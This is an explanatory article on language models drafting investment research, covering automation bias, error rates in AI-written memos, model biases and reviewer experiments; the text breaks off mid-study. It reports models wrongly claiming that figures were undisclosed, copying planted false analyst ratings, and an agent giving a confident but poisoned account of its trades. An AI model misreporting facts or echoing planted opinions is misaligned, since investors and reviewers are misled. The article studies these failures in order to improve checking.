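# Automation bias and accountability when language models work as investment analysts

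## How language models do investment research, and where people check it

Investment research works out what a company, bond or currency is worth, so that someone can decide whether to buy, keep or sell it. Analysts traditionally do this by reading accounts, talking to managers and customers, building forecasts in spreadsheets and writing up the results. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, large language models (AI systems, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, that are trained on text and can write and analyse it) have taken on a growing part of the reading and writing. Most firms that discuss this publicly say that a person still makes the decision.

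### Who does what

The sell side of the investment industry consists of banks and brokers. Their analysts each follow a group of companies, forecast earnings and publish ratings such as buy, hold or sell, and a supervisor normally reads a report before clients do. The buy side consists of the firms that invest the money, such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds. Analysts there read sell-side reports among other sources, but they write research memos for a very small audience, often just the portfolio manager, who has the authority to commit the fund's money. A research memo is an analysis that supports a decision to buy, hold or sell.

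Some funds hardly use memos. They trade on signals, which are scores or buy and sell calls that a computer produces for thousands of securities at once. This is called systematic or quantitative investing, as opposed to discretionary investing, in which a person chooses each position.

Other staff do not pick investments. Risk staff limit how much a fund can lose on one position or one kind of bet, compliance staff enforce the law and the terms that clients have set, and traders carry out the orders. Larger firms also have internal auditors and people who test models independently of the builders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, uses the standard name for this arrangement, the three lines of defence, which are those who build a model, those who validate it, and those who audit afterwards.

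Analysts had so much to read that they welcomed the new tools. Umesh Subramanian, then chief technology officer of the hedge fund Citadel, said in a talk that each analyst covers 40 to 50 stocks, plus the suppliers and other companies around them (Citadel, transcript of *Umesh Subramanian at Enterprise Data Tech Summit*, 2025). At four reports a year, the covered companies alone publish 160 to 200 sets of accounts, most of them in the same few weeks of each quarter.

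### One decision, from the filing to the order

In a hypothetical case, a maker of industrial pumps files its quarterly report one evening. Its operating margin has fallen to 11%, but the press release leads with an "adjusted" 14% that excludes restructuring costs. In one sentence deep in the notes, the company discloses that its largest customer, which accounts for a fifth of sales, will not renew its contract. Overnight, a language model at an investment fund reads the documents and drafts a memo that gives the margin as 14%, omits the loss of the contract and recommends buying the stock.

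Before any of this, software collects the filing and other documents for the model. At some funds, a model also sorts them so that analysts see only what is likely to matter. Data staff can catch a missing or corrupted file at this point, but they will probably not notice when the model wrongly filters out a document, because nobody reads it.

That happens more than one might expect. For Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, researchers at the hedge fund tested models on six sorting and reading tasks from analysts' daily work, with the investors' own labels as the standard. Given only a plain statement of each task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with the investors about half the time. Instructions from experts raised that to the mid-70s, and the best general model reached 78.2%, just under the 80% that investors expected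 of a tool they could trust. Bridgewater then trained an open model on labels that its experts had partly corrected. It reached 84.7%, which the firm found sufficient for daily work. So about 15 labels in every 100 still differ from the investors' own, and some of those are presumably documents that an analyst would have wanted to see. (The test names GPT 5.2 and 5.4, and stronger models have come out since.)

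The reviewer, usually the analyst who covers the company, sees the pump memo first and is better placed than anyone later in the chain to catch its two mistakes. The analyst can correct the margin by looking up one figure, but has to read the notes unprompted to find the lost customer, because no line in the memo looks wrong.

The portfolio manager then reads the memo or the analyst's summary of it. A good manager may remember that a competitor has just announced a large new contract, wonder who had that customer before, and send the memo back. Few managers would open the filing. If nothing seems wrong, the manager approves the purchase, and this approval is what firms usually mean by sign-off.

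After that, the checks cover the order rather than the research behind it. Risk staff and their software compare the order with the fund's limits, and compliance staff compare it with the list of shares the fund may not trade. The pump order passes because the position is small and no rule requires a sound reason for the purchase. Traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. A trader might query the order's size or timing but has no reason to look up a pump maker's margin. The last chance to catch the mistake comes when someone compares the company's results with the memo's forecast, after the fund has bought the shares.

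Six or seven people may have handled the order. Only the analyst had the filing to hand and a reason to open it.

### Assistant, one input among several, or researcher

In the pump memo, the model works as an assistant. It reads and drafts, and a person decides what to do with each piece of work. Firms describe this use more than any other. The Star's *Citadel debuts new AI tool for equities investors, CTO Subramanian says* (2025) describes a chatbot that draws on transcripts, filings, brokerage research and Citadel's own investment strategies, flags risks, and writes research and reading lists to fit an investor's portfolio. By December 2025, nearly all of the firm's equities investors used it regularly. Hedgeweek's *Millennium rolls out personal AI ‘twins’ to more than 7,000 employees* describes a broad rollout at another hedge fund.

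AI Street's *Citadel Reveals AI Assistant* quotes Subramanian on the firm's rule for its tool: "We don't want PMs [portfolio managers] offloading their human investment judgment to AI." At the data summit, he had said that handing a machine the judgment a person needs to have is "one good way to lose money". When the interviewer asked whether he saw that happening, he replied that he was not saying it happens, but that the firm has to make sure it doesn't. His answer is fair, but it describes a policy rather than how carefully Citadel's managers read what the chatbot writes.

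By October 2026 the rule had become more specific, and firms were using AI more ambitiously. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, which summarises a Business Insider report on a Bloomberg conference in New York, reports that Citadel encourages its fundamental teams (the ones that study individual companies) to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but discourages them from letting it form an investment thesis independently. The article also says that some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that do research on their own. The rule and this practice are compatible only if people keep the research separate from the thesis, which is hard to do because whoever selects the evidence has already leaned towards a conclusion. At the same conference Greg Bond, chief investment officer of the fund manager Man Group,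 warned of "cognitive surrender", meaning that staff become too dependent on what AI produces.

Bridgewater's assistants also help choose what to study. Bridgewater (2026) says its "Pocket Analyst" completes hours of exploratory research in minutes. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a Bridgewater team leader, speaking at a New York conference in October, described agents that suggest research topics to investors, with summaries and supporting evidence. The investors decide whether to dig deeper, but they choose from a list that the software drew up. Their findings go back into a store of more than 100 million documents used for later research, so a mistake they miss could come back as evidence.

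According to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026), Man Group's agents reduce the information on each company to a small set of key questions, with "humans in the loop". Antoine Forterre, the firm's finance and operating chief, said in June 2026 that the analysis takes 80% less time, so a ten-hour job now takes two. The figure does not show whether anyone spends part of those two hours reading the original documents, which a client would want to know.

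A model can also supply one input among several, typically a number. Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, describes such work in Sury, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*: students have models score the transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss results with analysts, for tone or for contradictions between the prepared remarks and the answers. A fund can add such a score to its other predictors. In the simplest version the combined score is a weighted sum,

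S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is one input and each w its weight. If the model's score is wrong by an amount e, the total moves by w × e, so with ten equally weighted inputs an error of one point shifts the result by a tenth of a point. This dilution matters because no one is going to read thousands of scores one by one. People check the method before the fund relies on it and watch the results afterwards. The protection weakens if the other inputs share the mistake, for example if an analyst's estimate in the same formula rests on a model's summary of the same call.

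The third use gives the model the most independence. It works as an agent that researches by itself over many steps and hands over a finished proposal. The best-documented example is Man Group's AlphaGPT. In AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, the portfolio manager Ziang Fang explains that the system proposes a signal, writes the code and runs a backtest (a trial on historical data) before any person sees the output. The idea then goes through the same research review and investment committee as a human researcher's. Developers inspect the code line by line, and neither people nor the system may change a hypothesis after seeing the results. Once a signal is live, the firm compares its performance with the performance predicted during research.

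On Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in July 2026, Man Group's chief technology officer, Gary Collier, recalled that 15 or 20 models had passed every stage, including the human committee (The Transcript Desk, *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*). The agent must write out an economic rationale in English before it writes code, and Collier does not want the firm ever to explain a trade with "The AI did it". WatersTechnology's *Man Group sees alpha-generating strategies from agentic AI* reports that he had also told a London audience that committees vet these strategies and that there is no straight-through process.

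The count is hard to reconcile with Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*, which cites a 2025 Bloomberg report of several dozen approved signals. Perhaps one model combines several signals. Neither figure comes with the number of proposals the committee rejected, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is. There is also some tension between the firm's own statements. Fang says that people review every step, while Tushara Fernando, the head of data and AI, told the podcast that Man Group wants recruits who are "happy not to be in the weeds or in the loop". Fernando was talking about automation in general and Fang about one research process, so they may both be right, provided someone still reviews that process in detail.

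Bridgewater goes further than Man Group in what it tells investors. On *AIA Labs*, the web page of its AI research unit, Bridgewater says that it aims to build a fully artificial investor and that its systems already manage billions of dollars. An earlier notice, *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools*, says that AI generates the investment logic for one fund strategy, the AIA Labs Macro Strategy. The newer wording on the AIA Labs page covers portfolio management, trading and risk management across the firm. Both versions warn that the outputs "will inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error".

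The role people play at the end of that process is less clear. Sury writes that Bridgewater's dashboards require a portfolio manager to sign off on any suggested trade and, more generally, that models do not make the decisions at the successful funds. He gives no source for the Bridgewater claim. In its own notice, Bridgewater keeps open the option of using AI tools "directly for investment and asset allocation decisions" once it has determined that its oversight is adequate. The notice deserves more weight than a commentator's account, and it does not promise that a person approves each trade.

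Staffing affects all this as much as policy does. The young funds in Hedgeweek's *AI-powered hedge fund startups seek edge over industry giants* use fleets of AI tools to screen companies and recommend investments. A human manager remains responsible for the final decision, but the teams are much smaller. In the pump case, such a team might have no analyst with the filing open. Where analysts remain, they still need a way to develop their skill. Toulon's *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not* reports a poll by the Alternative Investment Management Association, a trade body, in which 74% of buy-side professionals picked portfolio managers as the job least likely to be affected by generative AI. The association also asked how future managers will learn judgment if AI does the junior work.

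### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Bond's "cognitive surrender" is a new name for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the 1990s while studying how people work with automated aids in aircraft cockpits. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine, as when the analyst passes on the 14% margin. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the analyst overlooks the pump maker's customer. In Mosier and Skitka's simulated flights, some participants with an aid made these errors even though the instruments showed the true state of the aircraft throughout.

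The same thing happens outside aviation. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket. Its satellite positioning had lost the signal more than a day earlier, but the officers kept trusting the position on the automated display. An investment reviewer's job is arguably harder than a pilot's or a ship's officer's, because reading the notes to a set of accounts can take an afternoon, while checking a second instrument takes seconds. Reviewers also find out about their mistakes more slowly than pilots do, because shares often rise after a bad memo and fall after a good one.

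Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is good. Evidence of it goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple statistical rules generally made predictions about patients as well as clinicians did, or better, and many clinicians were unwilling to accept the result. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the tendency in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it forecast better than a person. A portfolio manager who gives up on a generally sound system after one bad memo is doing much the same.

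So the share of memos a reviewer rejects doesn't show whether the reviewer checked them. Ren and colleagues use an invented trade to illustrate how little an approval may be based on. On Day 1, a trading agent receives an altered headline about an upgrade of NVIDIA and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and, after an approval, 1,000 more on Day 5. On Day 9, a loss triggers a review. The agent's own account gives a coherent thesis with a stated confidence of 90%, and only someone who checked the source feed could have known that the headline was missing from it.

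Their rule is that nobody should sign off a stage on the agent's account alone. Research on trading agents offers little help in enforcing it. The survey lists ten kinds of record that a later investigator would need, and the record of who approved or overrode an order ranks eighth by how often studies keep it. Even a complete record would show who approved an order but not what they had read. Robeco (2026), an asset manager, lists human sign-off, along with data quality and validation history, among the things around a model that may set one investor apart from another. Sign-off can only do that if the person signing has checked the work.

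## What a model's research memo gets wrong, and how to check one

Luo, Gong and colleagues' November 2026 paper, *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, clarified how much a person has to check before signing off on a memo. They had four AI agents write 1,440 memos and compared the claims in them with the companies' own disclosures. About one claim in 70 contradicted the disclosures, but four memos in ten contained at least one such claim, and readers can't identify it from the memo's text alone.

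### Checking 77,272 claims

The researchers, at Columbia University and New York University, chose 30 large companies, three from each of ten sectors, and the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025. For each of the 360 combinations, they collected the company's quarterly or annual filing, its earnings release and, where available, presentations and call transcripts. Four agents each wrote one memo per combination, using only those documents. Each memo was 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures. The researchers instructed the agents to leave out ratings and price targets, and to write that a figure was not disclosed when they could not find it. Two of the agents were coding tools, Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). The other two were the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash.

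Software then split each memo into claims, 54 on average, and searched the same bundle for evidence on each one. It looked up the reported value for a revenue figure, redid the calculation for a growth rate, and looked for a supporting passage for an explanation. Evidence counted only if it concerned the same company, period, measure, accounting basis and unit, so a full-year number should not have counted as contradicting a quarterly one.

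The software gave each claim one of five labels. Opinions and disclaimers were "not applicable". Supported claims were "verified" or "partially verified", and checkable claims that the evidence in the bundle did not settle were "unverified". A claim was "refuted" only if matching evidence directly contradicted it, and the study counts nothing else as an error. Even so, the software labeled 1,063 claims, or 1.4%, as refuted. Wrong numbers made up 73% of these and wrong growth calculations 15%. Nearly all the rest were false statements that a company had not disclosed something.

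People rechecked 200 of the refuted claims and agreed with the software on 188. If 6% of all refuted labels are mistaken, as in that sample, and each mistaken one was the only refuted claim in its memo, the share of memos with an error would fall from 39.7% to about 35%. The errors that the software missed are harder to estimate because the paper describes an audit of the "verified" label but still has placeholders where the results belong. The true share of flawed memos could well be higher than 40%.

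### Why a low error rate spoils so many memos

Suppose each claim in a memo has the same chance p of being wrong, and that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. A claim is then right with probability 1 − p, and all n claims are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one wrong claim = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Luo and colleagues call a memo contaminated if it has at least one refuted claim. If errors were independent, a memo with 54 claims and a 1% error rate per claim would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, chance of being contaminated. They give this formula but do not use it to predict their results, because they expected errors to cluster. Putting their error rates into the formula shows how much the errors cluster.

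| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Contaminated memos, if errors were independent | Contaminated memos, actual | Refuted claims per contaminated memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% | 1.54 |
| All four | 53.7 | 1.38% | 52% | 39.7% | 1.86 |

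The formula overshoots for every agent, and by far the most for Codex, whose errors were concentrated in fewer memos. Twenty-five of its memos had six or more refuted claims, and no other agent had more than one such memo. Codex also made 132 of the 134 false statements that something was "not disclosed". Without those, its error rate drops to 1.19%, the same as Qwen's.

Codex's memo on Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, shows how one mistake can lead to several refuted claims. The memo covers the quarter that ended on 2 February 2025, and seven of its 47 claims were refuted because of four mistakes. Codex wrote in the table, the discussion of what drove results and the conclusion that comparable sales growth, which leaves out effects such as newly opened or acquired stores, was not disclosed. The growth was 0.8%, according to the earnings release in the bundle. Two more refuted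 claims, each a separate mistake, wrongly say that figures for sales inside and outside the United States were not disclosed. The other two repeat one wrong figure for sales per square foot.

The missing 0.8% matters because Codex led with net sales up 14.1% and reached a "constructive" verdict. A reader who saw both figures would at least have asked where the rest of the growth came from. Home Depot (2026) reported a year later that the quarter had 14 weeks instead of 13, and that the extra week added about $2.5 billion, or about half of the $4.9 billion increase. The company also spent $17.6 billion on acquisitions that fiscal year.

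The software missed other problems in the same memo. Under the heading for the latest quarter, Codex put sales of building materials at $52.8 billion, decor at $51.8 billion and hardlines at $48.6 billion, though total sales that quarter were $39.7 billion. These are clearly full-year figures, but the software marked them partially verified. It fully verified an operating cash flow of $19.8 billion, also a full-year figure. Codex also wrote that no listed driver had declined, one sentence after reporting a 0.3% fall in decor. The software made the opposite error too, finding no evidence for an average purchase of $89.11, which is exactly the figure Home Depot gives. The study's totals are a reasonable guide to how often memos contain errors, but its labels on any one memo also need checking.

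A better model helps less than one might hope, because bringing contamination below 5% in a memo of 54 claims requires an error rate under 0.1% by the formula, about a fourteenth of what the study found. That rate could be somewhat higher if errors cluster in the same memos. Paying more for the model made little difference in the study. The 360 memos cost about $543 with GPT-5.5 and $16 with qwen3.8-flash, and the contamination rates were only four points apart. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody has yet run the same test on them. Shorter memos have fewer errors, but only because they contain fewer facts. The study would not count an omission, such as the pump maker's lost customer, as an error, because the software checks only the facts that a memo states.

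All four agents worked from a closed set of documents. Agents that search the web and cite what they find have a harder job. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a test from the bank JPMorganChase, four such agents wrote counterparts to 100 professional analysts' reports on 25 large US companies. The share of claims that did not appear in the cited sources ranged from 11% for OpenAI's agent to 34% for Grok's. These figures are not comparable with 1.4%, because a claim can be missing from its source and still be true, and the agents ran older models such as OpenAI's o3. But when a claim is missing from its cited source, a reviewer cannot use the citation to check it quickly.

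### Errors of judgment that no fact check finds

Every number in a memo can be right while the recommendation owes little to any of them. To see this, researchers have to control the evidence. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, took 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 index for five years and gave six models equal amounts of evidence for buying and for selling each one. A separate model had written the arguments, and each predicted a rise or fall of 5%. The models had to answer buy or sell, ten times per stock, with the arguments in random order. The bias score is

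(buys − sells) / (buys + sells),

so zero means an even split and 1 means that the model always bought.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.92 on technology companies, equivalent to 96 buys in every 100 answers. GPT-4.1 was much closer to neutral, scoring 0.13 on technology and −0.23 on makers of household staples. Five of the six models favoured technology most, and all six preferred larger companies. GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.09 for the largest quarter of companies to −0.16 for the smallest, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.87 to 0.66. Every company was in the S&P 500, so even the smallest were large. The study attributes this to popularity, because the models have read more about famous companies.

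A model's lean towards buying may be reasonable, since shares have risen more often than they have fallen, and the model may know something useful about a company that the arguments leave out. It is more worrying that the models often kept their preference when most of the evidence went against it. They changed their answer almost every time when given only arguments against their earlier preference, but much less often when given a mixture in which the contrary arguments outnumbered the supporting ones, say three to two. In a related test, the contrary arguments predicted a move of 15% and the supporting ones only 5%, yet most models reversed themselves less than 60% of the time. The models with the strongest preferences were generally the least likely to change their answer.

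This applies directly to memos because real filings nearly always contain mixed evidence. A confident answer isn't reassuring either, because DeepSeek-V3 put almost all its probability on one choice even when the arguments were perfectly balanced. The experiment is artificial, though, since analysts rarely reduce an argument to a single percentage and a fund can usually decide to hold. Lee and colleagues also concede that models trained to reason step by step might notice the imbalance and answer accordingly. The scores are for models from 2025, so a fund would have to repeat the test on whatever model it uses now.

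Other preferences come from the way people ask. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 score 3,575 company filings while playing different roles. Energy companies averaged −0.355 when the model acted as a risk manager and −0.072 when it acted as a credit specialist. When a model chooses between two investments, its choice may also depend on which comes first, according to research reviewed in *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026). A reviewer who sees only the finished memo won't know which role or order was used. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) also cites work by Cao and colleagues in which models trained in the United States were more optimistic about Chinese companies, apparently because of gaps in their training data.

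Models also copy opinions they find in the text. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports, each of which opens with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. They asked 19 models for their own rating under three conditions: with the opening sentence left in, with it removed, and with a false rating in its place. GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst on 87.4% of reports when the real rating was removed and 94.6% when it was left in. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 79.5% to 90.6%.

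The false ratings are the better test. On its own, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports, so if it had ignored the false ratings, it would have matched them on about that many at most. It matched them on 33.5%. GPT-4.1 matched 48.8%, and the small open model Mistral 7B matched 60.4%. Larger models did not always resist better, since the least affected model, at 11.5%, was Google's Gemma 7B, one of the oldest small models tested.

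It is less clear whether the copying costs money. The researchers also compared ratings with later share returns, which they had sorted into 30% bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. Analysts and nearly all the models that saw their ratings were right about 33% of the time. Removing sentences with strongly opinionated words raised most models' accuracy by a few points, but even the best reached only 37.7%, below the 40% that answering "neutral" every time would have scored. A model that has read a broker's note may add nothing to it, so its agreement with the note does not give a reviewer a second opinion.

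A model can also base a decision on only one or two of the factors that matter. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, investment horizon and other traits varied almost independently, and had four GPT models divide each client's money among 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models to see which traits predicted the allocations. The client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for how much GPT-4o put into shares, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4, so the newer model relied more on other traits. Web search spread the money more widely but made GPT-5.4's portfolios for different clients more alike.

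Some researchers think relying heavily on stated risk tolerance is broadly appropriate, and there is no single right portfolio to compare with. Ross and Lo reply that suitability also depends on how much risk a client can afford, which income and time horizon help determine. Each recommendation in the experiment looked sensible and came with a fluent explanation, so checking a few of them would have revealed nothing wrong. A stock memo could have the same problem if it discusses margins, debt and competition at length but its recommendation follows last quarter's sales growth. This is a guess, since the experiment did not test memos, but a reviewer can test it by changing the model's inputs.

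### An order for checking a memo

Checks that have a definite answer are a sensible place to start. They are quick, later steps depend on them, and if the results are bad enough, the reviewer can send the memo back before spending an afternoon on it.

The reviewer first traces each number to its place in the filing and confirms the unit, sign and period. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scoring scheme for this kind of output, treats a claim with no traceable source as a failure even if it turns out to be true, which is a sensible rule for memos as well. Simple arithmetic also catches a surprising number of errors. For example, sales of three product lines cannot total $153 billion in a quarter when the whole company sold $39.7 billion. If one of a memo's 54 claims is wrong, someone who checks ten has a 19% chance of finding it, so software should look up all the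 numbers and leave people the ones it cannot settle. Because errors cluster, one confirmed mistake is a good reason to check the rest of the memo line by line. These checks do not catch correct but misleading figures, such as Home Depot's 14.1%.

Next the reviewer checks what each figure measures. The pump maker's 14% margin is an adjusted figure. It appears in the press release, so a simple lookup would confirm it, and only a reviewer who asks what was adjusted will find that the reported margin is 11%. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos for Luo and colleagues found similar confusions, including operating cash flow used in place of free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending. Comparisons between companies need the same check because, as Home Depot warns, other companies may define measures with the same name differently. This step can correct the figures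 in a memo but can't supply missing ones.

To find missing disclosures, the reviewer has to read the filing independently of the memo. It works best to list the few facts that matter most before reading the memo, then check whether the memo includes them. The reviewer should also search the filing for anything the memo marks "not disclosed", which takes a minute and would have found the 0.8%. Looking for a lost customer in the notes takes far longer, and software can't yet be relied on to do it. The reviewer should also look for events after the reporting period, since the study's checker tended to leave these unverified. Even a careful reader will not find facts that the company didn't disclose or that were in a document missing from the bundle.

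Then come the assumptions that drive the valuation. A common shortcut values a company as

V = C / (r − g),

where C is next year's cash flow, r the return that investors require and g the rate at which the cash flow grows for ever. With r at 9% and g at 3%, the company is worth 16.7 times its cash flow. Raising g to 4% makes it 20 times, so one point of growth that nobody argued for adds 20% to the value. Errors from earlier steps also end up here. If the pump memo applies a fixed multiple to profit, using 14% instead of 11% overstates the company's value by 27%.

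Haque and colleagues checked whether assumptions were explicit, backed by several years of history or by comparable companies, and tested against a range of outcomes. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), the agents scored between 1.45 and 2.00. Professional analysts at one firm scored only 1.91, so a reviewer can't assume that people's memos do this well either. The agents' revenue forecasts were off by 19% to 25%, compared with 11% for the analysts. The agents' target prices were on average 10% to 34% too high three months later, compared with 8% for the analysts.

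The agents did better than the analysts on some measures. They forecast free cash flow much more accurately, and over six months their buy and sell calls were right more often. But they wrote their reports after the event, and although they were told to use only earlier sources, later information may have influenced them. A reviewer can check whether an assumption is supported and how much the memo's conclusion depends on it, but not whether it will come true.

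The reviewer checks the conclusion last, after forming an independent idea of what the evidence supports. Experiments on judgment suggest running the memo again with any broker's rating removed, or with the model given a different role. Reversing one important fact is probably the most revealing test. If the contract renewal changes from lost to secured and the recommendation stays the same, the contract had no part in it. Each test needs several runs because a model's answer can vary by chance. A second model is a weaker check than it seems, because it may well share the first one's preferences. Spain's securities regulator has its own list of reasoning failures to look for.

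These tests can show that a particular conclusion does not follow from its evidence, but they will rarely reveal a general bias toward large technology companies, since any one recommendation to buy such a company may be sound. *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026), a post on CFA Institute's blog, advises investors to watch whether a tool's ideas keep clustering around big, popular names, and to search deliberately among companies that few analysts follow. To detect clustering, a fund needs a record of every recommendation by sector and company size, including those its reviewers rejected.

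## Do people notice when the model is wrong? The experiments

Most people who ask a machine for an answer accept it, even when it is wrong. In puzzle experiments published in 2026, people who consulted a chatbot accepted nearly three quarters of its wrong answers. Trained professionals do better in some experiments. But in a German field experiment, bankers who had the final say over a machine's investment advice changed much of it without making it more accurate, and customers followed the advice more readily because a banker was involved.

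### Puzzles and a chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, write about "cognitive surrender", the phrase Greg Bond of Man Group used as a warning. They use it to mean that a person stops reasoning and adopts the machine's answer as their own, which is broader than automation bias. Their three experiments at the Wharton School address the simpler question of how often people accept wrong answers.

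The 1,372 participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with an AI assistant could open a chat window beside each question, ask anything and then type any answer they chose. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer about half the time and the obvious wrong one otherwise, always with a short explanation. Because the researchers planted the errors, it matters little that newer models would solve these puzzles easily.

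In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the assistant, which they opened on just over half of the questions. When they opened it, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the assistant answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

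The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer without the assistant. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, although it also covers questions on which people never opened the chat. If the assistant affected only those who opened it (52.8% of the time when its answer was wrong), it lowered their accuracy by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 percentage points. So roughly a third of the wrong answers that people accepted replaced a right answer they would have given on their own, and the rest matched a mistake they would have made anyway. A firm that relies on a reviewer to catch errors would count both as failures.

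The assistant also made people more confident. Those who used it put their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for people working alone, and those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the assistant had misled them as when it had helped. Higher ratings did go with somewhat better odds of being right, but a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a memo is correct.

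The second and third experiments changed the conditions. This table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer once they had opened the chat.

| Experiment and group | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
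| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The 228 people with a 30-second limit opened the chat about as often as the 257 without one, and accepted wrong answers about as often. The limit mainly hurt their ability to find the right answer. On a question that everyone had to answer unaided, accuracy was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it. In Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, people replaced 19.7% of the wrong answers they saw with the right one and 7.1% with another wrong one. Under time pressure, they replaced 6.2% with the right answer and 13.8% with another wrong one. An analyst in the busiest weeks of results season may therefore reject a wrong claim without correcting it, and a count of overrides would not separate such cases from successful corrections.

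The results under the time limit also show why people use these tools. When the assistant was correct, participants who consulted it regularly got 71.3% right, more than twice the unaided figure.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Even so, they got 45.5% of questions right when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no assistant. The design does not separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, which matters to a fund because its staff are well paid but get very little feedback.

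Across all the experiments, including a small extra online sample, people accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers they saw. This pooled figure is better to quote than the 79.8%, which comes from the first experiment alone. People who said they trusted AI accepted more wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test accepted fewer.

It is hard to say whether a professional reviewer would do better or worse than the participants. Analysts know their companies and can lose more than 20 cents over a bad memo. But the participants answered one short question at a time, with an assistant that was wrong often enough, half the time, to make a wary person doubt it. A memo makes dozens of claims, of which perhaps one is wrong. Participants also chose when to ask, while an analyst who receives a finished memo sees the model's view before forming one. Shaw and Nave caution that they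 used one kind of puzzle in a single session, so the experiments do not show what people learn from months of working with the same tool. The planted errors were also all wrong answers rather than omissions.

### A banker's name on a machine's advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied real investments. One of Germany's largest savings banks was considering offering customers personal loans as an investment. The researchers trained a neural network, a statistical model rather than a language model, on about a million past loans. It correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans held back for testing. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then again after seeing the model's risk rating. They earned €10 for each correct recommendation among two drawn at random.

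With the rating, the bankers' recommendations moved closer to the machine's, but 30% still differed. The bankers were on average three percentage points less accurate than the machine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few bankers in the sample, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from roughly eight points worse to two points better than the machine.

These figures also show that the bankers' changes were about as accurate as a coin toss. A loan either defaults or it doesn't, so whenever banker and machine disagree, one of them must be right. If they disagree on 30 loans in 100 and the bankers end up with three fewer correct predictions than the machine, the bankers were right on 13 or 14 of the 30 and the machine on 16 or 17. However, the bankers saw only the seven facts about each loan that the machine had used and never met a borrower, whereas an analyst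 who has spoken to a company's customers has something to add.

In the second stage, the researchers recruited visitors to two branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each had €100 to invest in each of ten loans, with a chance of receiving the actual return on one decision. They made each decision once without advice and once with it. The researchers told 45 customers that the advice came from an AI, 42 that it came from a banker working with an AI, and 43 that it came from a banker. Both groups told about a banker saw the same recommendations, which were those the bankers had most often reached with the AI's help.

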